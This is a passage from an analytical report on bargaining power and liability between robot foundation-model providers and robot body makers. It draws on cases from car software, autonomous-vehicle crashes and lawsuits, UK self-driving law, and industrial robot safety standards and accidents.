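Like phones, robots are made by many companies that could share a layer of software, and several firms now present themselves as the Android of robots. Google's example suggests that a software provider can publish open weights and still keep considerable power. The provider could reserve its newest model, fine-tuning service or library of trained skills for body makers that agree not to ship altered versions or rival models. Competition law might not stop this in time, because the EU rule applies only to companies that are already dominant, and Google's conditions had been in force for at least seven years before the Commission's decision.

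However, robots have no established app store. Phone buyers expect to install dozens of apps from other companies, and a phone without them is nearly worthless. A warehouse buys a robot to move crates, and it loses little if the robot does that well with a less popular model. A robot model provider would therefore have to keep its customers through better performance, better data or high switching costs, and rivals can challenge all of these more easily than they could challenge the Play Store. This could change if developers begin to sell robot skills that run on only one model.

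Injuries also affect the bargain. An operating system rarely hurts anyone, so Samsung could accept Google's software with little fear of injuries. A robot foundation model chooses the robot's movements, so its mistakes can hurt people. The body maker in the earlier example earns $500 a year from each robot because its bodies are easy to replace. If one robot in 200 causes a $100,000 claim each year and the body maker has to pay, the claims consume the whole $500. If both companies expect these claims, the licence fee should fall to compensate, because no other body maker would accept the old price either. The greater danger is a fault that neither company expected, such as the one in the Note 7, because a body maker with thin margins has far less money than Samsung to survive it.

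Robot bodies also differ from one another much more than phones do. Nearly every Android phone has a touchscreen, a similar processor and a camera on each side, and an app that works on one usually works on the others. Robots differ in their number of joints, their hands, their cameras and the force with which they respond to a command. PC makers had the BIOS, which gave Microsoft's software a common interface to different machines. A robot model provider that wants Microsoft's position needs a similar interface, and it matters who owns it. IBM owned the original BIOS and lost its advantage as soon as other companies could write their own.

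## What did car software show?

The rise of the PC impressed car makers, although it had ended badly for IBM. In the late 1990s Ford, Fiat, Chrysler and others planned to hand over the design and production of complete dashboards, front ends and seats to large suppliers, then bolt these sections together themselves. If the plan had worked, some of the suppliers might have become as powerful in the car industry as Intel was in PCs.

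*Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs* (Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, 2015) uses interviews from those years to explain why this did not happen. An OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, here means a car maker. Theories of modular design had some influence on the plan. At one of the three big American car makers, managers told product engineers to read Baldwin and Clark's *Design Rules* and a book by Christensen. Baldwin later told the researchers that she and her colleagues had worried more about suppliers gaining too much power, as Intel had, than about whether the theory fitted cars.

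General Motors and Ford turned their parts divisions into separate companies, and suppliers merged to win the larger contracts. By 2004 ten suppliers had sales of more than $10 billion, up from three in 1992. The suppliers also wanted to design standard sections and sell the same ones to several car makers, but the car makers refused. Their purchasing staff feared that the supplier of a whole section could exploit their dependence on it. Their engineers often redid the suppliers' design work because they did not trust it. Fiat gave up the plan by 2001, and Ford disbanded its task force in 2003.

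The car makers continued to buy most of their parts from suppliers, but they kept the designs proprietary and made them bid against each other. The car makers' share of the value that they and their suppliers captured stayed above 70 percent from 1984 to 2004, while in computers most of the value moved to specialised suppliers. Some car makers later took work back from their suppliers. In 2005 car makers bought 70 percent of their seats complete from one supplier. Ten years later they bought 70 percent as separate components and hired another firm to assemble them.

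Jacobides and colleagues attribute this partly to the car makers' responsibility for the whole vehicle. A car maker has to satisfy the regulator that the car is safe and answer for defects, including those in parts it did not make. It therefore needs engineers who understand how the parts work together. These engineers can also judge a supplier's work, reject it and fit another supplier's part instead, which gives the car maker better alternatives in a negotiation. The suppliers came to see certifying a whole car as a burden they did not want.

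It also helped car makers that they owned the brands and controlled the dealers, and that a new model took four to six years, which was long enough to notice a mistake and reverse it. The study cannot separate the effect of liability from the effects of these advantages, because every large car maker had all of them at once. Most of the interviews also date from 1998 to 2003, when a car's software mattered far less than it does now.

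The same researchers returned to the question nine years later in *Revisiting Disruption* (MacDuffie, Jacobides and Tae, 2024). They wrote that battery makers, which many analysts had expected to take over the industry, seemed "neither willing nor able" to assume the legal responsibility. Car makers were weaker in software. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, admitted that 150 companies had written the software in its cars and that Ford could not understand all of it. Ford decided to write its own, which it had never done. Volkswagen set up a software subsidiary and had so much trouble with it that both the subsidiary's head and Volkswagen's chief executive lost their jobs. A company that is good at fitting engines, brakes and bodies together is evidently not always good at software. The researchers interviewed almost nobody from China, where car makers were giving much more of the car to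 software companies.

### SAIC and the soul of the car

SAIC, a state-owned car maker in Shanghai, at first refused to rely on a company such as Huawei for autonomous driving. In 2021 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was offering to supply all of a car's systems, leaving the manufacturer to design the body and market and service the car, according to the trade publication DIGITIMES. At SAIC's annual meeting, an investor asked about working with companies such as Huawei on autonomous driving (Monika, 2021, *SAIC Motor’s chairman says SAIC unwilling to cooperate with Huawei*). The chairman, Chen Hong, objected that with a complete solution from outside "it becomes the soul and SAIC becomes the body", as translated in CnEVPost's *SAIC chairman rules out using Huawei's self-driving technology* (2021). SAIC wanted to keep the soul in its own hands. Huawei replied that such partnerships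 did not suit every car maker.

SAIC could refuse a deal with Huawei while its joint ventures with Volkswagen and General Motors sold well. Then Chinese buyers turned to electric cars with more advanced software. China Daily reported that electric and plug-in hybrid cars made up 30.6 percent of SAIC's sales in 2024, compared with 47.6 percent nationally. BYD overtook SAIC that year as China's bestselling car maker. In the bargaining formula, SAIC's alternative to a deal had become much worse, while Huawei's had improved because it had already developed brands with four other car makers.

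In February 2025, SAIC and Huawei signed a broad cooperation agreement. Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIC Motor, Huawei team up to advance smart electric vehicles* (2025) lists several SAIC brands that had already used Huawei's driving or cockpit technology, so the agreement was a smaller change than it appeared. Two months later, the companies presented a joint brand, Shangjie. SAIC assigned more than 5,000 employees to it and set aside 6 billion yuan (about $821 million), according to China Daily's *SAIC, Huawei launch new marque Shangjie* (2025).

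The division of work was close to what Chen had feared. KrASIA's *SAIC and Huawei team up on new EV brand* reported before the launch that the first model would be an existing SAIC car with a largely unchanged exterior and new Huawei electronics and software. Huawei had also placed its own staff inside SAIC's operations. SAIC still provides the factory. It is spending another 1 billion yuan to modernise the plant, according to a company announcement, *上汽集团与华为终端再次深化协同，共同推动尚界品牌向上* (闫, 2026).

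But Shangjie is a small brand, and SAIC kept control of its other brands. Shangjie delivered just over 50,000 cars to dealers from January to August 2026, according to the announcement. Gasgoo's *SAIC Motor Sells 2.741 Million Units in First Eight Months* (2026) reports that SAIC's total for the same months made it China's largest car maker again. Huawei's partnership brand thus accounts for a little under 2 percent of SAIC's 2.741 million cars, so most of the company's recovery must have come from elsewhere.

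Smaller partners have depended on Huawei far more. Seres, which builds the AITO cars, made a profit of almost 6 billion yuan in 2024 after four years of losses, so a body maker can profit from such a partnership. But Seres also agreed to pay 11.5 billion yuan, nearly twice its 2024 profit, for a tenth of the Huawei business that supplies its technology.

### Wayve, Mobileye and Nvidia

Nissan's agreement with Wayve, a British company that trains AI models to drive, is closer to the arrangement between a robot's model provider and its body maker. Wayve supplies the software but builds no cars, and Nissan chooses the sensors and other hardware. "We'll work with the vehicles they have," Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told AFP. The first car with the new system should go on sale in Japan in the 2027 financial year, and Nissan is the first car maker to commit to Wayve's software across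 many models, according to Just Auto.

Nissan will sell the system under its own name, ProPILOT. Earlier versions used chips from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, so Nissan can change the technology inside while its customers see the same product. Wayve can't reach those customers without a car maker. But Nissan would probably need years to train an equally good model itself, and other car makers can buy Wayve's software too. Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis all invested in Wayve in early 2026. This fits a pattern MacDuffie and colleagues found in batteries and ride-hailing, where established car makers bought stakes in the newcomers that threatened them.

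EVMagz expects the Nissan system to qualify as Level 2 on the industry's automation scale. At this level the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible for the driving. Wayve and Nissan have therefore put off the hardest part of their deal, which is deciding who pays for a crash when no human was supposed to be watching the road.

Mobileye shows that a supplier can be very successful without controlling its customers. It sells a camera chip with software that interprets the images, and car makers have put its chips into more than 200 million cars. Yet its revenue was only about $1.9 billion in 2025, and it has lost important customers. Tesla and Zeekr both learned enough to do without it. Tesla stopped using Mobileye's technology in 2016, after a fatal crash, and developed its own. Zeekr, the Chinese brand that first sold Mobileye's most advanced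 driver-assistance system, later moved to its own software on Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia sells the computer, and the customer can write the driving software itself, buy it elsewhere or take Nvidia's. Nvidia's agreement with Mercedes-Benz is an unusually clear example of how two companies can split the revenue. Mercedes told investors in 2023 that it pays less for the chips upfront and shares later software revenue with Nvidia. In January 2026 Nvidia published an open-weight driving model, which should increase demand for its chips. Cars brought in only about 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its financial year to January 2026, so no single car maker can put much pressure on it.

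### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by software from the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had bought the car and added its own sensors, computers and driving system for testing. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was watching a television show on her phone.

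The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact. Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when it was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The system classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path.

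The system registered that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding in such an emergency. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The design relied on Vasquez to intervene. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

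Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber both told the investigators that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Volvo had enabled Uber to set the car up this way.

Volvo later simulated what its braking would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the figures are probably optimistic. But after the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available alongside its own software, so the conflict could be solved.

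Volvo's emergency braking did roughly the job of a robot's safety controller. A model provider may be tempted to ask for a similar exception, because a safety controller that often stops the robot makes the model look bad. If a body maker agrees, it removes the one protection it understands better than the model provider does.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of test drivers as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lack of oversight, but did not list Volvo. Uber rarely reviewed camera recordings that could have shown how its drivers behaved, and it had recently cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

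In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family, Fortune (2019) reported.

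The only person convicted was the one with the least power over the system's design. The case is an incomplete precedent for robots because Uber both wrote the software and operated the car, so no court had to decide whether the operator or a separate model provider was to blame. It does suggest that a body maker can avoid legal trouble when another company openly takes over the driving.

### Takata

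A car maker's position is much worse when it builds a supplier's faulty part into its own cars. Takata, a Japanese company, made airbag inflators with a propellant that deteriorated in heat and humidity and could then explode too violently, spraying metal fragments at the driver. The inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States. Car makers there had to recall about 67 million of them in the country's largest recall.

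In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to fraud for giving car makers false test data, and to pay $1 billion. Of this, $25 million was a criminal fine, $125 million went to a fund for injured people and $850 million was for the car makers. Takata filed for bankruptcy in June. A competitor, Key Safety Systems, bought most of its business for about $1.6 billion but did not take on liability for the faulty inflators.

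The car makers remained responsible because American recall rules cover defects in every part a car maker originally installed. Customers brought their cars to Honda, Toyota or Ford, which had to replace the inflators for free. Divided across the American recall alone, the $850 million comes to less than $13 an inflator. Seven car makers also agreed to pay owners about $1.5 billion in total to settle claims over lost value and expenses, not including repairs or claims by injured people. The owners had accused the car makers of knowing about the danger, which the companies denied.

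The car makers had a strong legal case against Takata, their airbag supplier, which had admitted deceiving them. But Takata was by then judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages it owed. The car makers had great power over Takata while it was in business, but that power was of little use once they needed its money. Honda was large enough to pay for the repairs for years, but a company that sells a few thousand robots might go bankrupt after its supplier did.

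### Benavides v. Tesla

If one company makes both the car and its software, a court only has to divide the fault between the company and the driver. A federal jury in Miami had to do this in August 2025 for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that the driver has to supervise. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle and two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

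Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and he accepted part of the blame. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for, and that the company's marketing led drivers to trust it too much. The jury found that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate, and held Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent.

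The jury put the harm at $129 million. Under Florida's rules, Tesla owed only its own share, about $43 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla announced that it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

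More than four-fifths of the award therefore depended on how the jury saw Tesla's conduct, including what the company had told its customers, rather than on Tesla's one-third share of the fault. If a supplier like Wayve had provided the software, the jury would have had to divide the fault among three parties, and the car maker might have had to pay the punitive damages because of its advertising, even if the mistake was in the supplier's model. The verdict also shows that Level 2 status protects a manufacturer less than it seems to, since a manufacturer can tell the driver to pay attention and still have to pay damages for a crash in which the driver did not.

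### One responsible company under British law

The United Kingdom has tried to settle part of this question in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human watching it. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers to the government for how the vehicle drives. The law commissions that proposed the system in 2022 expected this company to be the car maker, the software developer or a joint venture of the two. The companies decide between themselves which of them applies for the role.

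This entity must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to do the job. It must keep the vehicle up to the safety standard for as long as the authorisation lasts, including after every software update, and give the regulator information. If the vehicle breaks traffic law or drives dangerously, the government can order changes, impose a fine, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company that hides or falsifies safety information commits a crime, and its managers may be guilty too.

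While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, but they still have to insure it and take over when the car alerts them. If a vehicle has no such person, a separate licensed operator has to oversee the journey. Under this law, the prosecutor in Tempe would have shifted attention from Vasquez to Uber only if the government had authorised the car. Uber was still testing it, and a test driver remains responsible.

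Compensation works differently, under rules that go back to the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an authorised car hits a cyclist while driving itself and causes £200,000 of harm, the cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The car's insurer pays the £200,000, or less if the cyclist was partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who was legally responsible, such as the company that trained the model or the one that made a faulty brake, but it has to prove the defect or carelessness.

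The victim therefore gets paid without waiting for the companies to settle which of them is liable, a dispute the Act does not resolve. The authorised entity is responsible to the regulator for the vehicle's behaviour, but that does not by itself make it liable for the £200,000. The insurer could recover the money from the software company even if the car maker holds the authorisation, or the other way round. If no one can find out what went wrong, the insurer bears the loss, and drivers eventually pay for it through their premiums.

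The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, after an earlier start for small trials of driverless passenger services. Some proposals would extend the idea of one responsible company to robots. Its effect on bargaining is hard to predict. The responsible company will need access to the other company's test results and the right to refuse an update, so it can argue for both in the contract. It should also want a higher price for taking on a duty that the other company avoids.

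### Companies that offer to pay

Some car makers have promised to accept responsibility without any such law. Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, announced in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. At the time, Volvo sold no car that could drive without supervision, so the promise created no immediate liability.

Mercedes-Benz went further with Drive Pilot, which it began to sell in Germany in 2022 and later in parts of the United States. The driver could read or watch a film while the car drove, and Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes that the system caused. The American version worked only on certain motorways, in daylight and clear weather, at up to 40 miles an hour. That mostly meant traffic jams, where driving is one of the easiest tasks on the road and collisions are rarely deadly. The driver had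 to be ready to take over within about ten seconds of a request, and lost Mercedes's protection if they ignored it.

In 2025, BYD offered something similar in China for automatic parking. If the car hits something while parking itself, BYD pays for the damage, and the owner's insurance premium doesn't rise. Parking accidents happen at walking speed and mostly damage bumpers.

These companies accept liability where they can limit how the customer uses the system and where the worst likely accident would cost little. All of them also design the whole vehicle or supervise those who do. The provider of a robot foundation model that works on many bodies and tasks can't rely on similar limits on use or accident costs, so a comparable promise would probably have to be restricted to a specific robot, task and workplace. Even a narrow promise may not attract customers. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out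 of its updated S-Class in early 2026 and now promotes a system, developed with Nvidia, that the driver has to supervise.

### Does liability protect the company that builds the body?

If car makers stayed in charge because they were responsible for the whole car, a software company should be able to take their place by accepting that responsibility. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has done so. It buys cars from manufacturers such as Jaguar, adds its own sensors and software, and runs them as driverless taxis. Passengers order rides in Waymo's app and pay Waymo. After some of its cars ran into gates and chains, Waymo itself filed a recall of 1,212 vehicles with the US safety regulator in May 2025, and corrected the fault with new software. Jaguar's role here is that of a parts supplier, with little of the liability or power.

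Very few companies could copy this. Waymo has spent many billions of Alphabet's dollars, and a victim who wins in court can expect to receive the damages. General Motors owned a similar business, Cruise, which failed despite General Motors' long experience with car accidents. In October 2023, a Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise at first did not give regulators a full account of the dragging. California suspended its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis a year later.

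The Chinese evidence also weakens the argument. SAIC had all the responsibilities of a car maker, and decades of experience with them, when it let Huawei supply the software for a new brand. It changed its mind because it was losing customers. Being liable gave SAIC good reasons to keep control of the software, but did not help it make software that people wanted. SAIC has handed over the software in less than 2 percent of its cars, and a weaker company would have had to hand over more. But SAIC's size and its other brands explain this at least as well as its liability does.

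Liability therefore seems to protect the companies that accept it from competition more than it earns them profit. It keeps out companies that can't or don't want to bear the cost, such as the battery makers and the large parts suppliers, and gives those that do a reason to keep their engineering skills. The protection ends once a rich software company decides to accept liability too. A car maker that can no longer judge the software but is still liable for it carries a risk it can't assess, as Takata's customers did with a single part.

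A small robot body maker therefore seems to be in a weak position. It may be liable for the whole machine, as a car maker is, but it often has no team that can test a robot foundation model, no second model ready and little money in reserve. It also lacks the time that car makers had. Ford took about five years to see that its plan was failing and could still go back because the suppliers' designs changed slowly, whereas a model provider can replace the software in every robot overnight.

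## What did industrial robots show?

The maker of a factory robot is usually responsible only for the arm, unlike a car maker, which is responsible for the whole car. A new arm from Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, comes with motors, a control cabinet and a handheld programming unit, but no gripper, fence or program for its task. The danger depends largely on that task, such as stacking cartons or welding truck parts, and Fanuc may not know what it will be when it sells the arm.

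The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 classifies such products as partly completed machinery, meaning an assembly that is almost a machine but can't perform a specific application by itself. The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive in January 2027, keeps the category. Someone has to finish the machine and take responsibility for it, and in most factories that is the integrator.

### From the arm to a working cell

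The arm maker first writes assembly instructions and signs a declaration of incorporation, which lists the safety requirements the arm already meets. The declaration also states that nobody may put the arm into service until someone has declared that the finished machine complies with the law.

The integrator then designs the cell, which is the arm plus its gripper, conveyors, fences, sensors and control program. It decides what the cell will handle and who will come near it, including cleaners and the technicians who clear jams. For each task, the integrator works out what could hurt someone, how badly and how easily. It removes hazards by changing the design where it can, puts guards or sensors around those that remain, and uses warnings and training for any risk still left.

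Much of this depends on measurement. Suppose the open side of a cell has a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when someone breaks one. If the arm takes half a second to stop and a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the speed safety engineers usually assume, the person covers 0.8 metres before the arm is still. The curtain has to be at least that far from the danger, plus an allowance for a hand reaching through. A heavier gripper makes the arm slower to stop, so the curtain has to be farther away. The arm maker can publish stopping times for various loads, but the integrator chooses the load.

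After testing the cell, the integrator signs a declaration of conformity for the whole cell and attaches the CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU rules. From then on, European law treats the integrator as the cell's manufacturer. A factory that buys an arm and builds a cell for its own use has the same duties.

The international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, follows the same division. Part 1 is for the arm maker and covers the robot itself, including its emergency stop, its speed limit during manual operation and the reliability of its safety functions. Part 2 is for the integrator and covers the application, meaning the robot with its tool, workpiece, surroundings and task.

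Both parts were revised in 2025, for the first time since 2011. Part 1 now divides robots into two classes, with lighter requirements for small, slow and weak ones, and both parts address cyberattacks that could affect safety. Part 2 now incorporates a formerly separate specification on people working beside robots, which includes limits on how hard a robot may press or strike different parts of the body. The committee replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The arm maker alone can't promise safety, because an arm that is safe next to a person when it holds a sponge isn't safe when it holds a knife.

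In the earlier warehouse example, the body maker would follow Part 1 and the integrator would follow Part 2. Neither part contains separate duties for a model provider.

### Who has had the power

Four companies have long led the market: Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan, the Swiss-Swedish group ABB, and KUKA, a German company with a Chinese owner. *24 Fun Facts about Industrial Robotics*, a newsletter post by ameliakmichael, puts their combined share at around half, while the 2023 figures in a chart on the data site Voronoi add up to 38 percent.

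Each of the four sells its arms with its own controller and programming language, such as ABB's RAPID and KUKA's KRL. A factory with 300 Fanuc arms therefore has technicians who know Fanuc's software, a stock of Fanuc spare parts and years of programs that run only on Fanuc arms. Replacing one arm with a cheaper brand saves some money on the arm but adds costs for training, spare parts and reprogramming. These high switching costs are the arm makers' main source of bargaining power over existing customers.

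It has given them much less power over new ones. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). China installed 354,000, or 59 percent, and the United States came second with almost 38,500. The federation expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Many of the buyers are new factories with no old programs to protect, which probably helped Chinese arm makers win customers. These companies have supplied more than half of their home market since 2024, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

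Foreign suppliers recovered slightly in China in 2025. Their installations there rose 27 percent, compared with 15 percent for Chinese makers, whose share of the market fell from 57 to 55 percent.

Few arm makers earn much from this growth. By ameliakmichael's figures, the median profit margin is just over 4 percent across the industry and just under 1 percent for Chinese makers, even with large subsidies. The arms are fairly cheap. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 for each of the roughly 540,000 arms that factories installed in 2024. The finished cell often costs two or three times as much as its arm.

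Specialist gear suppliers are in a better position. Nabtesco, a Japanese company, estimates that it makes about 60 percent of the precision gears for the joints of medium and large arms, and Harmonic Drive Systems, also Japanese, is strong in smaller ones. They sell to competing arm makers, so they lose little when one brand takes customers from another. Chinese gear makers have begun to offer cheaper alternatives.

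The integrators are mostly small local firms that know one industry or region well. An integrator promises its customer a working line, but depends on a much larger company for the arms. *FitzThors Engineering Inc v Kuka Robotics Corp* (Thrash, 2026), a US court opinion, concerns one such integrator. FitzThors had agreed to help automate the factories of Shaw Industries, a flooring maker, and later sued KUKA for fraud over a sale of machinery. The judge threw out part of the suit and let the rest continue.

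A government can have more power than any of these companies. In October 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor with large stakes in AI developers, agreed to buy ABB's robot business for $5.375 billion. EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026) reported that SoftBank received notice on 4 November 2026 that China's office for security reviews of foreign investments had prohibited the purchase in China. ABB confirmed the ban, according to dpa-AFX's *China Blocks SoftBank's Acquisition Of ABB Robotics Business* (2026). By 7 November the companies had not said whether SoftBank would still buy the rest. If it does, it will own a maker of robot arms that has no business in China, the largest market for its products.

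### The death of Wanda Holbrook

On 7 July 2015, a robot on an assembly line killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at the Ventra Ionia car-parts plant in Michigan. Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of the plant, had bought the line's robots from Fanuc and hired Prodomax, a Canadian integrator, to build the line.

The line had six enclosed zones with retractable walls between them. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, federal judge Jarbou (2021) wrote that robots in zone 130 put hitch parts into holders in zone 140, where other robots welded them and a robot from zone 150 took them out. The walls stayed partly lowered so that the arms could reach over them. To enter a zone, a technician had to press a button outside its door and wait for a green light. The system then stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls around it, while the other zones kept working.

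On the day of the accident, the robot from zone 150 could not pull a crooked part out of its holder and stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150 correctly, but to free the arm she had to get into zone 140. She climbed over the lowered wall, which was only 37 inches above a platform in front of it, when she should have gone back out and used that zone's door.

Zone 140 therefore still had power, and the wall on its far side was still down. After Holbrook moved the stuck arm, the sensors in zone 140 apparently registered the holder as empty, although there was a part in it. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause this mistake. A robot from zone 130 reached in with a new part and crushed Holbrook's head.

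Within hours, the line had a new program that stopped every zone when any door was opened. The robots needed no change. Under the earlier program, one jam did not halt the entire line, but a technician in the wrong place could be within reach of a robot that was still working.

### Why injured workers sue the suppliers

Holbrook's husband, William, sued the robot companies Fanuc, Nachi and Lincoln Electric, as well as Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax, according to The Register's *Family of technician slain by factory robot sues everyone involved* (2017). "The robot from section 130 should have never entered section 140," he argued in his complaint. It lists her employer, Ventra Ionia, only as a "nonparty", according to Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman’s Death*. Yet safety inspectors had found that the plant was not using lockout, a procedure in which technicians lock the machine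 so that it can't restart while they are inside. They fined the plant $7,000, according to Food Manufacturing's *widower sues equipment manufacturers*.

The usual reason for leaving out the employer is workers' compensation. In the United States, the employer's insurance pays an injured employee's medical costs and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault, but nothing for pain or grief. In exchange for this coverage, the employee gives up the right to sue the employer, with narrow exceptions such as deliberate harm.

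Suppose the worker in the crate accident has medical bills of $60,000, loses $90,000 in wages and has pain that a jury would value at $250,000. Workers' compensation typically covers the medical bills and two-thirds of the wages, $120,000 in all. The other $280,000 can come only from a company other than the employer, such as the integrator, the body maker or the model provider. If the worker sues one of these suppliers and wins the full $400,000, the employer's insurer can usually claim back its $120,000. The supplier then pays for everything, even if the warehouse was partly to blame, and in many states it cannot recover any of the money from the warehouse unless their contract includes an indemnity.

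The first person known to have been killed by a robot was Robert Williams, who died at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. His family sued Litton Industries, which had supplied the system, and a jury awarded them $10 million in 1983.

### Who was left in the Holbrook case

The robot companies left the Holbrook case one by one. A judge released one of them in August 2019 because its machines had played no part in the accident, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. In June 2021 the parties agreed to drop Fanuc, and by September only Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax remained.

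The main dispute was whether the line's control program was a product. The program ran on a separate computer that controlled when the robots moved and which zones stopped when someone opened a door. William Holbrook argued that it was not a product, so that he could sue for ordinary negligence, and the companies argued that it was. Michigan's product law does not offer strict liability, which is the usual reason victims prefer to sue under product law. It also limits damages for losses such as grief, unless the defendant was grossly negligent.

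Jarbou agreed with the companies. Michigan's law counts every component as a product, and the robots could not have worked together as a line without the program. She also considered the program part of the line's design. It didn't matter to her that Prodomax had written the program at the plant after installing the machines.

Her reasoning would fit robot brains well. The model would be a component of the robot, and an integrator's fine-tuning at the customer's site would be part of the design. But the decision is one federal trial judge's prediction of how Michigan's courts would rule. The law firm Faegre Drinker warned in *Software Liability* (2022) that it might be an outlier, since most courts had found that software was not a product.

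The ruling cleared Flex-N-Gate completely. The company had ordered the line, but both sides agreed that Flex-N-Gate was neither a manufacturer nor a seller, so no product claim could succeed against it.

Prodomax also tried to have the claims against it dismissed, arguing that Holbrook had misused the line by climbing the wall. In Michigan, a manufacturer is not liable for misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen. Jarbou pointed out that Prodomax had foreseen this misuse, because its own engineering manager had testified that the walls were there to prevent it. In September 2021, she therefore let the product claims against Prodomax continue. She did not decide whether the line was defective, and no verdict on that question appears to have been published.

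The integrator was thus the last company left in the case. It had made neither the robots nor the rule that Holbrook broke, but it had designed how the zones worked together. Fanuc left by agreement, so its departure is harder to interpret. A trial against it would probably have been difficult for the plaintiff, because American courts generally do not hold the maker of a sound component liable for a dangerous design that someone else builds around it.

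### The suit against Tesla and Fanuc

An arm maker has a weaker defence when the danger is inside the arm. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, sued Tesla and Fanuc's American company for $51 million on 19 September 2025, according to Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit* (2025). He was helping an engineer take apart a Fanuc robot at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. As the engineer tried to remove a motor from the base, the arm "suddenly and without warning released with great force", according to the complaint, quoted by Manufacturing Dive. The arm allegedly knocked Hinterdobler unconscious, and he puts his medical bills so far at $1 million.

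No control program was moving the robot, so Fanuc can't simply blame an integrator. Fanuc could still blame Tesla, which had allegedly put the robot in an area unsuitable for such equipment. Tesla will probably rely on workers' compensation. Unless Hinterdobler can show that Tesla was not legally his employer, he will need one of California's narrow exceptions to keep Tesla in the case.

He also alleges that Tesla introduced new safety rules for the robot after the accident and has refused to give him its video of the accident, The Independent reported. The video could matter more than the new rules, both to him and to Fanuc, because American courts generally don't accept a later safety measure as proof of earlier fault. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported since he sued, so these remain allegations.

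### Does the integrator survive?

Programming is a large part of what customers pay integrators for, and a robot foundation model could take over much of it. The International Federation of Robotics already reports that easier programming and integration are making robots cheaper to install and attracting new kinds of customers. Physical Intelligence's deburring customer is an early example. For some narrow jobs, a body maker can sell a finished machine that needs no integrator, as already happens with floor-cleaning robots.

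But integrators have survived easier programming before. Since 2008, the Danish company Universal Robots has sold arms that a factory worker can program by moving them through a task by hand. Many customers still hire an integrator because the arms also need a gripper, a way to hold the parts, a connection to the other machines and a risk assessment.

Suppose an integrator charges $100,000 for a cell, excluding the arm but including $40,000 for programming. A model that does three-quarters of the programming cuts the bill by $30,000, leaving $70,000 of work for the integrator. If the lower price attracts 50% more customers, the integrator earns slightly more than before. But some of the saving will go to the model provider as a licence fee, so the price will fall less and attract fewer new customers.

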